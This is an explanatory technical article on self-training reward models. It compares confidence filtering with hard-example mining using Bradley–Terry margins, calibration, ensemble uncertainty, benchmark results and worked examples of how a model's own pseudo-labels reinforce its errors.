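# Confidence filtering and hard-example mining in reward model self-training

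## How a reward model is trained and how it labels its own data

A reward model reads a prompt and a response and returns a number, which is higher for responses people would prefer. Developers train it on preference pairs, each with a prompt, two responses, and a label marking the better response. People usually provide the labels, which costs money, so researchers have looked for ways to use unlabelled pairs. In self-training, the reward model labels these pairs itself and then trains on its own labels, called pseudo-labels. Developers can use confidence filtering to keep only the pairs where the model assigns a high probability to the response it picks. They can also use hard-example mining, which concentrates on pairs that are difficult for the model.

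### What the model is for, and what its labels cost

Reward models are part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a technique used to train ChatGPT. They are trained on human comparisons because most people can say which of two answers they prefer, but nobody can write a formula for a good answer to an arbitrary question. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect comparisons and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to make the language model more likely to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. This last step uses the reward model's scores in place of human judgments because the language model produces far more responses than anyone could read. The scores can also be used to pick the best of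 several responses to show a user (best-of-N sampling) and to label preference pairs for training other models.

Lambert estimates that, as of 2026, one human preference label costs around $1 or more, sometimes above $10 per prompt, while a label from a leading AI model costs under $0.01. In 2023, *RLAIF vs. RLHF* estimated $0.67 for a human label and $0.06 for an AI one. The two estimates cover different tasks, but the gap seems to have grown from about tenfold to a hundredfold or more.

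The price per label also leaves out much of the cost of labelling. Lambert says a small contract with a labelling company costs about $500,000 over six weeks, and the buyer should expect to throw away much of the early data while the instructions are being refined. Labels become outdated quickly, because they help most when the responses come from the model being trained or a closely related one.

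One reason to use self-training instead of AI labels is that a developer whose model is already among the strongest may have no stronger model to label its data. Lambert adds that AI labels are consistent but biased, so a model trained on them can pick up the labeller's systematic mistakes. *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argued that good AI labels need large, expensive models, but this is now a weaker reason because 100,000 such labels cost less than $1,000 at current prices.

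### From two scores to a probability

Most reward models rest on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If the model gives the first response the score r₁ and the second the score r₂, then

P(first preferred) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ is the sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The difference r₁ − r₂ is called the margin. A margin of 0 gives a probability of 50%, 1 gives 73%, 2 gives 88% and 3 gives 95%. The probability depends only on the margin, so adding 5 to both scores doesn't change it. A score is therefore meaningful only relative to another score for the same prompt.

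Training needs a loss, a number that is large when the model is wrong and that the training procedure tries to make small. For one labelled pair it is

loss = −log σ(r_better − r_worse).

The loss is about 0.05 when the better response scores 3 points higher, 0.69 when the two scores are equal, and 3.05 when the worse response scores 3 points higher. Developers usually start with an ordinary language model, add a small output layer that produces a single score, and adjust the weights to lower the average loss over all the pairs.

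A model of this kind scores each response alone, while a pairwise preference model reads both responses at once. To build a pairwise model, He and colleagues put the prompt and the two responses, marked A and B, into a template and train a language model to answer with the letter of the better response. The probability it gives to "A" is the probability that the first response is better. Because such models can favor whichever response comes first, He and colleagues shuffle the order when they prepare the data.

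A pairwise model reads both responses together, so it can compare them line by line, and its preferences need not form a single ranking. It could prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no set of scores can express. But it doesn't score a response on its own, as standard RLHF requires, and ranking many responses takes many comparisons. A model that scores responses singly needs only 64 scores to rank 64 responses, which form 2,016 pairs. *West-of-N* (Pace, Mallinson and colleagues, 2024) uses both kinds of model, and researchers call both reward models. Its pairwise model runs a tournament to find the best and worst of 64 responses, which then become a training pair for the model that scores responses singly. If a pairwise model gives probability p that the first response is better, log(p / (1 − p)) serves as the margin.

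Several experiments on easy and hard pairs use direct preference optimization (DPO) instead of training a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO as a way to train a language model on preference pairs without a reinforcement learning stage. DPO scores a response as β log(π(response) / π_ref(response)), where π is the model in training, π_ref is a frozen reference copy, and β is a constant that controls how far π may drift from π_ref. This score, which the paper calls the implicit reward, is high if training has made the response more likely. The full expression has one more term, but it depends only on the prompt and cancels when one response's score is subtracted from the other's. The difference is the margin in the same −log σ(margin) loss, so a language model trained with DPO has margins and confidences just as a reward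 model does.

### Checking a reward model

The obvious check is to count how often the model picks the better response in pairs it has never seen. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, observed that accuracy on the older test sets tops out between 60 and 70%, because the human labellers disagreed with each other. They assembled 2,985 pairs in which one response is better for a reason that someone can verify, such as a bug or a wrong fact. Guessing scores 50%. The pairs fall into four categories:

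- Chat (358 pairs) sets a good answer to an everyday request against a weaker one.
- Chat Hard (456) has trick questions and near-miss answers, including well-written responses to a slightly different prompt.
- Safety (740) tests whether the model prefers a refusal when the request is dangerous, and a real answer when the request only sounds dangerous.
- Reasoning (1,431) sets correct code against buggy code in six programming languages, and correct mathematics against incorrect.

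The best open model in the ranking scored 96.9% on Chat but 76.8% on Chat Hard, so an average over the four categories can hide large differences between them.

RewardBench is an imperfect measure of reward models. Test prompts leaked into training data, and *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports that the makers of Skywork-Reward, a leading model, had to remove 4,957 overlapping pairs from their training set. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) also found that among the top models, higher RewardBench scores went with worse results after RLHF.

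*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is the direct successor to RewardBench, with 1,865 prompts, most of them new. It covers factuality, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several right answers. Outside that last domain, the model has to find one correct response among four, so guessing scores 25%. Reward models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original, and the best in the 2025 paper reached 84.1%. Across 113 reward models, the score tracked best-of-N performance closely, with a correlation of 0.87. It predicted reinforcement learning results much less well. Every reasonably good reward model gave about the same result there, and one built on a different model family from the chatbot often helped little, so a small difference in benchmark score is a poor guide to the quality of the final chatbot.

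No single benchmark has become standard. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports results on RewardBench 2 and four other benchmarks, while *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (November 2026) still uses the original RewardBench, together with RM-Bench, which tests whether a model notices small errors in polished responses. There are also specialised versions, including *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) for individual users' tastes and *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) for long research reports. He and colleagues tested their self-trained models on the original RewardBench.

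### The self-training loop

Pace and colleagues trace self-training to a 1965 paper. It suits reward models because a language model can easily produce unlabelled pairs by writing two responses to any prompt. He and colleagues use a typical procedure.

1. Train a first reward model on the seed labels, a small set of labels from outside. For a model with 2 billion parameters, they used 175,000 labelled pairs, a quarter of their collection, and hid the labels on the rest.
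2. Run that model over the unlabelled pool. In each pair, the response it gives the higher probability becomes the pseudo-labelled winner.
3. Select. They keep a pair if its confidence, the probability the model gives to its own pick, is at least 0.8.
4. Train again on the seed labels and the selected pairs together.
5. Go back to step 2 with the new model. They ran three rounds.

Each round starts from the seed labels, and the latest model relabels the whole pool, so a pair that passed the threshold in one round can fail in the next or pass with the opposite label. About 135,000 pseudo-labels passed in the first round, 231,000 in the second and 228,000 in the third.

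Confidence filtering and hard-example mining differ at step 3. He et al. argue that some selection is essential because training on all the pseudo-labels would only reproduce the model that made them.

The pseudo-labels in step 2 can be hard or soft. A hard pseudo-label records only which response won and discards the probability, so training treats a 55% pick and a 99% pick the same. ("Hard" here means all-or-nothing, not difficult.) A soft pseudo-label keeps the probability. If the model gives the first response probability q of winning, the loss in the next round is −q log σ(m) − (1 − q) log σ(−m), where m is the new model's margin r₁ − r₂. When q = 1, this is the ordinary loss. He et al. use hard pseudo-labels.

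### Five pairs

Suppose a reward model has finished step 1 and meets five unlabelled pairs. The margins are invented.

| Pair | First response / second response | Margin r₁ − r₂ | Pick | Confidence | Kept at 0.8? | Mined as hard? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Capital of Australia: Canberra / Sydney | +3.0 | first | 0.95 | yes | no |
| 2 | Letter of condolence: curt / kind | −1.8 | second | 0.86 | yes | no |
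| 3 | News summary: complete / patchy | +1.2 | first | 0.77 | no | no |
| 4 | Two short poems about autumn | −0.4 | second | 0.60 | no | yes |
| 5 | Algebra solution: sign error / correct | +0.1 | first | 0.52 | no | yes |

A confidence of 0.8 corresponds to a margin of log 4, or about 1.39, in either direction. The threshold therefore keeps pairs 1 and 2. If hard-example mining takes the two pairs with the smallest margins, it chooses pairs 4 and 5, so neither method uses pair 3.

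If the model's confidence is calibrated, so that picks made at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, its labels on pairs 1 and 2 are probably both correct. But the model could already produce those labels. It would learn more from pair 5, where its pick is narrowly wrong. Training on that pseudo-label would raise the faulty solution's score and could make the model more confident in its mistake. Training on a label from an answer key would lower that score instead.

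The questions are which pairs a reward model should train on, and whether the answer changes when the label comes from the model itself rather than from a person, a stronger model or an answer key. Pair 4 complicates both questions. Its margin is also small, but perhaps only because neither poem is better.

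## What confident and hard mean for a pair of responses

If a pair's margin is m, the reward model's confidence in its pick is σ(|m|). The formula gives a confidence for any pair, even on subjects the model has learned nothing about. A developer needs to know how often picks at a given confidence are right before using it as a filter.

### Calibration

A calibrated model's confidence matches its accuracy. A model is overconfident if its picks are right less often than its confidence implies. In a hypothetical example, a developer has outside labels for 1,000 pairs and groups them by the model's confidence.

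| Confidence | Pairs | Picks that are right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 400 | 58% | 2 points |
| 0.80 | 300 | 70% | 10 points |
| 0.95 | 300 | 80% | 15 points |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of pairs in each group. Here it is 0.4 × 2 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.3 × 15 = 8.3 points, or 0.083. This average understates the gap among the pairs the filter keeps, because the gaps are largest at high confidence. A threshold of 0.8 keeps the 600 pairs in the bottom two rows. Of their labels, 150 are wrong, twice the 75 expected if the confidences were accurate.

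A developer with outside labels can correct most of this overconfidence. Halving every margin turns 0.95 into 0.81, 0.80 into 0.67 and 0.60 into 0.55, all close to the true accuracies. This is temperature scaling, which *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) lists as the baseline method for calibrating a model after training. It doesn't change which response the model prefers in each pair or how the pairs rank by confidence. A filter that keeps the most confident 30% of pairs therefore keeps the same ones, but a filter with a fixed confidence threshold can keep different ones.

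Good calibration doesn't guarantee a useful filter. A model that is right 68% of the time and assigns 68% confidence to every pair is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't separate correct labels from incorrect ones.

Calibration is also an average, so it can hide large errors on one group of pairs. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a weather forecaster who predicts a 30% chance of rain on two kinds of day. If it rains on 20% of one kind and 40% of the other, the forecasts are still right on average. Similarly, a reward model could be right on 95% of the pairs where it is 95% confident, but the figure could be 99% for ordinary pairs and only 19% for an unusual kind that makes up a twentieth of them.

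### How well calibrated reward models are

Recent studies agree that a reward model's confidence helps predict whether it is right. *WildReward* (2026) tested this on RM-Bench by discarding predictions whose score difference fell below a cut-off. At a cut-off of 0.2 on that model's scale, about half the predictions remained, and 87% of them were right.

It is less clear whether a developer can take the probabilities at face value. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared four ways of building reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, using language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. On RewardBench, the expected calibration error (ECE) was mostly below 0.10. It would probably have been higher if the experimenters had not chosen their training settings partly for low ECE on a separate validation set. The smaller models gave many pairs a confidence near 0.5 and were slightly overconfident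 on the rest. Larger models gained less than expected on a score that combines accuracy and confidence, which the researchers attributed to greater overconfidence.

Training for the task seems to improve calibration a lot. In *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), a general 32-billion-parameter model had an ECE of 26.7% on RewardBench. Reward models of the same size, trained to predict a distribution over quality ratings, had ECEs of 10.6% and 5.2%. These errors come from grouped ratings (bad, normal, good), so they aren't directly comparable with those in *RewardUQ*.

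Reward models' confidence seems less reliable in mathematics. Thies and colleagues ranked the Bradley–Terry models on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard by calibration error and found that better calibrated models were usually more accurate. The link was strongest for safety and staying on topic, and weakest for mathematics and following precise instructions. They suggest this is because a response can be partly relevant, while one small slip makes a solution wrong. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) studied process reward models, which estimate at each step of a solution how likely it is to end in the right answer. These models consistently overestimated the chance of success, especially on harder problems and when a weaker language model had written the solution.

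A confidence threshold that works on a benchmark may let through many more errors on a pool of difficult math problems. He et al. published calibration curves for their own models, but a developer with a different pool would need to check calibration again with new outside labels.

### Uncertain models and divided people

A confidence near 0.5 can have two causes. One is epistemic uncertainty, where the model has not learned enough to tell which response is better and more training data would help. The other is aleatoric uncertainty, where people disagree about which response is better, so no amount of data would reveal a single right answer.

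Annotators often disagree about which response in a pair is better. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets in which several people had judged every pair, and found that annotators diverged on 39% of the pairs in one and 24% in the other. The researchers read samples of these pairs and traced most of the disagreements to taste or vague prompts. The preferred amount of detail contributed to about 40% of the sampled disagreements, and errors in a response contributed to 14 to 24%.

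Reward models reflect these divisions poorly. Zhang and colleagues found that a leading model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, had an average confidence of 0.84 on pairs where annotators agreed and 0.76 on pairs that most annotators called a tie, where it should ideally be near 0.5. Part of the cause may be that models are usually trained on the majority vote, which treats a three-to-one split as a plain win. When the researchers trained their own model on every individual vote instead, its confidence in the same dataset fell from 0.66 to 0.58 on ties and from 0.79 to 0.67 on agreed pairs.

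One model's probability doesn't show which kind of uncertainty is behind it, but an ensemble, a group of reward models trained slightly differently, provides more evidence. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022), each member starts as a copy of the same pretrained language model, gets a new final layer with random weights, and trains on its own random half of the preference data. If every member gives 0.5, that suggests aleatoric uncertainty, which *JUCAL* (2026) compares to several doctors all telling a patient they are too uncertain to make a diagnosis. If half the members confidently pick one response and half confidently pick the other, that suggests epistemic uncertainty, since the data allowed both conclusions.

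The standard measure of this uncertainty is entropy, H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 1 bit when p is 0.5 and 0 when the outcome is certain. The total uncertainty is the entropy of the ensemble members' average probability. The aleatoric part is the average of the members' own entropies, and the epistemic part is the remainder, which measures how much the members disagree.

| Four members' probabilities for the first response | Total | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part |
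|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.05, 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |

Training several large models takes a lot of compute, so many researchers use dropout sampling instead. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training. If the developer leaves it on afterwards, the same model gives a slightly different answer on each pass, and the passes can stand in for ensemble members. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Evolutionary Large Language Models Through Uncertainty-Enhanced Preference Optimization*, run ten passes over each pair, compute the epistemic part of the uncertainty, and favour self-labelled pairs with low values when choosing training data. Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *LEASE*, use an ensemble to filter pseudo-labels in simulated control tasks. They keep a label only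 if the members' confidence is high and their predictions vary little.

These methods may not separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty well. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, cite experiments in which the two estimates had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, so they were measuring nearly the same thing. Those experiments used models such as image classifiers, and reward models could behave differently.

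The boundary between reducible and irreducible uncertainty also depends on the model's inputs, which is why Gillis and Trappenberg call the split a modelling convention. Suppose readers disagree about two poems because some of them like rhyme. The disagreement is irreducible for a model given only the poems, but a model also given each reader's taste can learn to predict it.

For self-training, the bigger problem is that ensemble members can share a mistake. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) used one reward model to choose the best of many outputs, then scored the chosen outputs with other reward models. Those fine-tuned from the same pretrained model as the first also scored the outputs too highly, while those fine-tuned from a different pretrained model scored them significantly lower. Low disagreement within an ensemble is therefore weak evidence that a label is right, unless the members were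 fine-tuned from different pretrained models.

### Five meanings of "hard"

Papers on preference data use "hard" or "difficult" for at least five different properties of a pair.

| Meaning | How to measure it | What the measurement requires |
|---|---|---|
| Small margin | The current model's two scores are close | Only the model |
| High held-out loss | A model that did not train on the pair has a high loss against its label | An outside label |
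| Learned late | The model starts getting the pair reliably right only late in training | An outside label and repeated checks |
| Annotators disagree | People's votes are split | Labels from several people |
| Similar quality | The two responses earn similar ratings | Ratings from a trusted judge |

These properties don't always occur together. Annotators may disagree about whether a blunt answer is better than a diplomatic one, even though none of them thinks the two are close. Two proofs may differ only by a single symbol that makes one of them worthless.

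Pairs with a higher held-out loss also tend to be learned later. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, measured both with DPO. They computed held-out loss by splitting the data in half, training a model on each half, computing its loss on the other half, and averaging over three splits. They measured how late a pair was learned by recording the training step after which the margin in favour of the labelled winner stayed above 0.4. They followed 300 test pairs through 40 training runs, with four language models and ten subsets of the data for each. The models learned the pairs in much the same order in every run, and the correlation between a pair's average loss and its average learning step was about 0.93.

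Gao and colleagues take the stable order as a sign that some pairs are inherently difficult. Wrong labels would produce the same stability, because each pair's margin is measured against the same wrong label in every run. However, flipping the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs did not improve their results, which is evidence against that explanation.

*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (Qi, Xu and Jin, 2025) selects pairs with a small reward gap, which is the winner's score minus the loser's. According to a footnote, the gap is signed, so this is not the same as small-margin mining. If the labelled loser scores 3 points higher than the labelled winner, the gap is −3, which ranks as harder than a gap of 0. The method therefore needs labels, and it ranks the pairs the model gets badly wrong as hardest.

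For any one model, ranking pairs by signed gap is the same as ranking them by loss. Let d be the signed gap, which is the labelled winner's score minus the labelled loser's. The loss, −log σ(d), rises as d falls, so the pair with the lowest d has the highest loss. Qi and colleagues train on the pairs with the highest loss, while Gao and colleagues remove them.

The same formula shows why a model can't compute a meaningful held-out loss from its own labels. If the model supplies the label, the labelled winner is whichever response it scored higher. Then d is always |m|, and

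loss = −log σ(|m|) = −log(confidence).

A model's loss against its own label can never exceed log 2, about 0.69, and it ranks the pairs exactly as small-margin mining does. If the model is 95% confident in the wrong response, its loss is −log 0.05, about 3.00, against a correct outside label but only about 0.05 against its own, so the pair looks like one of the easiest in the pool.

A second model helps only partly. A developer could train two models on different halves of the seed labels and compute one model's loss against the other's pseudo-labels. A high loss would then mean that the models disagree, which is what the ensemble method measures, so this approach would also miss any error they share.

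### Three pairs to test the definitions

Consider three invented pairs and a reward model that has to choose between the responses in each.

- **Poems.** Two poems about autumn are equally good, and readers split evenly between them. The model picks one at 52%.
- **Proofs.** Two proofs are the same except that one divides by a quantity that could be zero. The model picks this faulty proof at 55%.
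- **Brain.** A user asks whether people use only 10% of their brains. One response is long and well organised, and explains how to unlock the other 90%. The other says in two sentences that this is a myth. The model picks the long answer at 95%.

| Pair | Loss against the model's own label | Loss against an outside label | Confidence filter at 0.8 | Small-margin mining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 0.65 | 0.65 or 0.73, depending on who is asked | Drops it | Selects it |
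| Proofs | 0.60 | 0.80 | Drops it | Selects it |
| Brain | 0.05 | 3.00 | Keeps it, with the wrong label | Never selects it |

The filter loses little by dropping the pair of poems. Small-margin mining selects the pair, and if one person then labels it, the developer has paid for an arbitrary label. Training on that label, or on the model's own pick, would teach the model to take a side on a question of taste. Votes from ten people, used as a soft label near 0.5, would correctly teach the model that the pair is a tie, but they would cost ten times as much. Real ties also may not have small margins. Given the average of 0.76 that Zhang and colleagues found, some ties probably pass a 0.8 filter with an arbitrary label.

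The pair of proofs is the best case for hard-example mining, because a mathematician or a proof checker can determine which proof is correct, and training on that label would teach the model something new. Confidence filtering discards the pair, so it loses that opportunity but also avoids training on the faulty proof. If the miner uses the model's own label instead, training raises the faulty proof's score.

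Margins alone don't distinguish the proofs from the poems. An ensemble might distinguish them if some members have learned to check for division by zero and others haven't. If none has, they may all give about 55%. The ensemble would then show the same pattern as for the poems, and the developer could wrongly conclude that more data wouldn't help.

Both strategies fail on the brain pair. It passes the confidence filter, so the model trains with the false answer marked as the winner. Small-margin mining ranks it near the bottom, so even a perfect outside labeller would never see it. An ensemble built from one pretrained model may not help either, since its members could all overrate polished writing.

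There is good evidence for that weakness. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used a language model to rewrite answers so that they were longer, vaguer, more flattering, fuller of jargon or more heavily formatted. For each change, three people judged each of 100 pairs of original and rewritten answers. The researchers tested four reward models and three chatbots acting as judges on the same task. The models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases, and the reward models did so more than half the time for vagueness and jargon. In a sample of the reward models' training data, when only one response contained jargon, annotators had chosen it 54.4% of the time, so training may have turned a slight preference in the labels into a much stronger one in the models.

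Bharadwaj and colleagues call these disagreements "miscalibration", but they counted wrong picks and did not measure confidence. Their rewrites were meant to change an answer's style, not to make it false. The study therefore makes errors like the one in the brain pair plausible, but it does not show how often a model makes them at 95% confidence.

Of the measures in the table, only the loss against an outside label identifies the brain pair, and a developer has to get that label before knowing that the pair is a problem. One way to find such pairs is to get outside labels for a random sample of the pairs that passed the filter. The same sample would also give an estimate of how many of the filter's labels are wrong.

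## What a model can learn from its own labels

A reward model that trains on its own pseudo-labels receives no new information about which responses people prefer. Training still changes the model, and the loss formula gives the direction and size of the change for a single pair.

### What one label does to the margin

Training adjusts a model's weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, which comes from the gradient, the slope of the loss. Take a pair with margin m, and let p = σ(m) be the model's probability that the first response is better. Let q be the label, from 0 (second response better) to 1 (first response better). The soft-label loss given earlier, −q log σ(m) − (1 − q) log σ(−m), has this slope with respect to the margin:

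−q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p = p − q.

Training moves the margin down the slope, so the push on the margin is q − p.

If the label is the model's current soft label, then q = p and the push is zero. If it is a soft label from an earlier version of the model, the push is toward that version's probability, so training on soft labels alone teaches the model to copy that version.

A hard pseudo-label, by contrast, widens the model's existing margin. If the model picks the first response with confidence c, then q = 1 and p = c, so the push is 1 − c. If it picks the second, then q = 0 and p = 1 − c, so the push is −(1 − c), which has the same size and again favors the model's pick. An outside label that agrees with the pick has the same effect, but one that disagrees gives a push of size c in the opposite direction. At 90% confidence, the model's own label widens the margin with a push of 0.1, while a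 contradicting outside label narrows it with a push of 0.9.

The push from a hard pseudo-label shrinks as confidence grows but never reaches zero. Suppose a model picks a response at 60% confidence and trains on that pick repeatedly, and each step adds the full push to the margin. Its confidence rises from 60% to 69%, then 75%, 80%, 83% and 85%. After five steps the pair would pass a filter set at 0.8, although the training added no evidence about which response is better.

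Entropy minimization, a technique from 2004, produces this sharpening without any labels. It adds the entropy of the model's predictions to the loss, so training favors confident predictions. With natural logarithms, the push on the margin m is m × p(1 − p), which has the same sign as m. The push is zero for a tie, strongest at a confidence of about 82%, and weak again near certainty. At 60% confidence it is about 0.10, compared with 0.40 from a hard pseudo-label, so entropy minimization has less effect on picks that are close to guesses.

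The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) gives two conditions for entropy minimization to be useful. The model must already assign useful probability to good solutions, and its confidence must correlate with correctness on the problems in question.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, tested how often this kind of training corrects a mistake. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter language model separately on each of 25 mathematics problems, rewarding it only for confidence in its own solution. On 22 of the problems, training made the model more confident in its initial answer, whether that answer was right or wrong. On the other three, two wrong answers became right and one right answer became wrong.

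The two corrections occurred because the model's default answer, built by choosing the most likely next word at each step, was wrong, while the sampled solution with the highest reward was usually right. Training moved the default answer toward that solution. A reward model has no similar better alternative to move toward, because a preference pair allows only two possible picks.

### How much of the push is toward the right answer

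The following calculation is a simplified illustration, not a published result. It takes one pair at a time, assumes that one response really is better, and ignores any effect on other pairs. Let a be the probability that the model's pick is right.

With its own hard label, the model gets a push of 1 − c toward the truth when it is right and the same push away from the truth when it is wrong. The expected push toward the truth is

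a(1 − c) − (1 − a)(1 − c) = (2a − 1)(1 − c).

With a correct outside label, every push is toward the truth. Its size is 1 − c when the model is right and c when it is wrong, which gives

a(1 − c) + (1 − a)c.

If the model is calibrated, a equals c.

| Confidence c | Expected push, own label | Expected push, correct outside label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.08 | 0.48 |
| 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
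| 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Outside labels are most useful where the model is least sure, which is the argument for hard-example mining. The model's own labels are useless there because half of them are wrong, and they are most useful at a confidence of 0.75. Even when the model is calibrated, one of its own labels always provides less than half the push of a correct outside label.

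The middle column also makes training on the model's own labels look better than it is. Its positive numbers mean that right picks gain confidence more often than wrong ones do. But the model's own label always widens the margin, so under these assumptions it never turns a wrong pick into a right one. Accuracy doesn't change, and calibration gets worse. Correct outside labels raise the model's confidence in some picks and lower it in others, and for a calibrated model these changes cancel on average. The model's own labels raise its confidence in every pick, so a calibrated model becomes overconfident.

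Outside labels contain mistakes too. Suppose they are right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated to the model's. Every number in the right-hand column then falls by 0.1. At a confidence of 0.9, an outside label is worth 0.08, the same as the model's own. At 0.99, the outside label's value is −0.08, so it does harm on average. A developer with an imperfect labeller therefore has a second reason to use the labels on uncertain pairs, provided those pairs have a right answer.

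The figures change sharply when the model is badly overconfident. Suppose it is 90% confident on a group of pairs but right on only 30% of them, perhaps because the wrong answers are longer and better organised. Its own labels then give an expected push of −0.04, away from the truth, while correct outside labels give 0.66, more than any value in the table. As with the earlier pair about using 10% of the brain, neither confidence filtering nor hard-example mining would catch these mistakes.

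### Confirmation bias

Confirmation bias occurs when a model trains on its own wrong labels and its errors grow stronger. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, measured it with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They kept the labels of either 500 or 4,000 images and hid the rest. They trained a network on the labelled images for ten passes, then used it to predict class probabilities for the unlabelled ones, which served as soft labels. For most of 400 passes, they trained the network on both sets and replaced the soft labels with its latest predictions after each pass.

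Soft labels by themselves should do little to change the network's predictions, but the researchers added an entropy term to concentrate each prediction on one class. They also tested two remedies. The first was to include at least 16 labelled images in each batch of 100 that the network processes before an update. The second was mixup, which trains the network on blends of two images, with their labels blended in the same proportion.

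| Method | Error with 500 labels | Error with 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain pseudo-labels | 52.44% | 11.40% |
| At least 16 labelled images per batch | 35.08% | 10.90% |
| Mixup | 32.10% | 7.16% |
| Both | 13.68% | 6.90% |

Networks trained on the labelled images alone had error rates of 43.64% with 500 labels and 19.26% with 4,000. The comparison is rough, because those networks had some extra training aids and a different test set. Still, plain self-training seems to have helped when the first model was fairly good and hurt when it was poor. The network's certainty on the images it got wrong rose dramatically during plain self-training, and both remedies reduced it.

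Mixup works partly by lowering the network's confidence. If an image is 70% frog and 30% truck, and its label has the same proportions, a network that predicts "frog" with near certainty incurs a high loss. Mixup also blends each wrong pseudo-label with the label of another image, which makes the wrong label harder to memorise.

Averaging two essays is harder than averaging two photographs, but softening the labels can reproduce part of the effect. If the pseudo-labelled winner gets a label of 0.9 instead of 1, the push on the margin becomes 0.9 − c, where c is the model's confidence in that winner. The margin then stops widening at 90% confidence and shrinks above that.

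Setting a minimum number of labelled images per batch prevents pseudo-labels from supplying nearly all of the training signal. With 500 labels, a batch of 100 would otherwise contain about one labelled image. Raising that number to 16 gives the network regular corrections from labels known to be right, but a minimum of 64 raised the error from 13.68% to 19.40%. The reward model procedure of He, Wang and colleagues (2024) needs such a minimum much less, because seed labels made up between 43% and 56% of its training data in each round.

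The two remedies aren't always enough. With 500 labels and a different network design, the error was 29.50% even with both, and Arazo and colleagues needed dropout and more varied image distortions to reduce it to 10.94%.

The training loss also included a term that discourages the network from putting every image in the same class. When that term was weak, increasing the entropy term's weight from 0.1 to 2 raised the error from 22.94% to 83.96%, close to the 90% expected from guessing. The equivalent failure in a pairwise reward model would be answering "A" every time. A developer could prevent that by shuffling the responses and requiring equal numbers of A and B picks, but this would not catch a model that always picks the longer response, because shuffling puts the longer response in each position equally often.

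Errors that survive early training also seem to persist. Wen, Pizarro and Williams (2022), in *Training from a Better Start Point*, trained small networks to separate two crescent-shaped groups of points, using a method that learns from its own confident pseudo-labels. The final pseudo-labels were about equally accurate with 5, 10 or 20 labels per group, but much worse with 2. Most of the correction happened in the first 25 of 200 training steps, and later training fixed few of the remaining mistakes. Adding better pseudo-labels from a separate clustering method for a short period helped most at the very start of training.

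This suggests using outside labels for the seed set before the loop starts, rather than relying on later rounds to repair a weak first model. The evidence comes from a toy problem, although Wen and colleagues saw a similar sudden drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10 as they reduced the number of labels.

The danger is greatest with hard labels. *CREAM* (2024), a method for language models that judge their own responses, addresses this by relying less on pairs that different reward models rank in different orders.

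### How one pair can correct another

Self-training improved accuracy in some of these experiments, which the one-pair calculation implies is impossible. The calculation leaves out that the model scores all pairs with the same weights. Training on one pair therefore changes the margins of others, and some of those changes can correct mistakes.

A hypothetical reward model scores a response by adding 2 if it is accurate and subtracting 0.1 if it cites a source. People prefer responses that cite sources, but the seed labels contained too few examples of this preference for the model to learn it.

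- **Pair A** sets an accurate response with a source against an inaccurate one without. The margin is 2 − 0.1 = 1.9, so the model picks the right response at 87%.
- **Pair B** sets two accurate responses against each other, and only one cites a source. The margin is −0.1 for the response with the source, so the model narrowly picks the wrong one, at 52%.

The model trains on its own label for pair A. With a step size of 1, the push of 0.13 raises both weights by 0.13, because the winning response has both features. The weight on sources goes from −0.1 to 0.03, so the model now picks the correct response in pair B. The model has learned something true from its own label because accuracy and sources go together in the unlabelled pair.

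If the model instead trains on its own labels for both pairs, the wrong label on pair B lowers the weight on sources by 0.475, far more than pair A raises it. The weight ends at −0.445, and the model is now 61% confident in the wrong response to pair B. Confidence filtering helps by removing hard pseudo-labels on uncertain pairs, which are the least reliable and also change the weights most.

But the filter can't detect whether the second feature deserves a higher weight. If the accurate response in pair A were simply longer, the same arithmetic would raise the weight on length. Many pairs like that would train the model to score long responses higher, including the false one about people using 10% of their brains.

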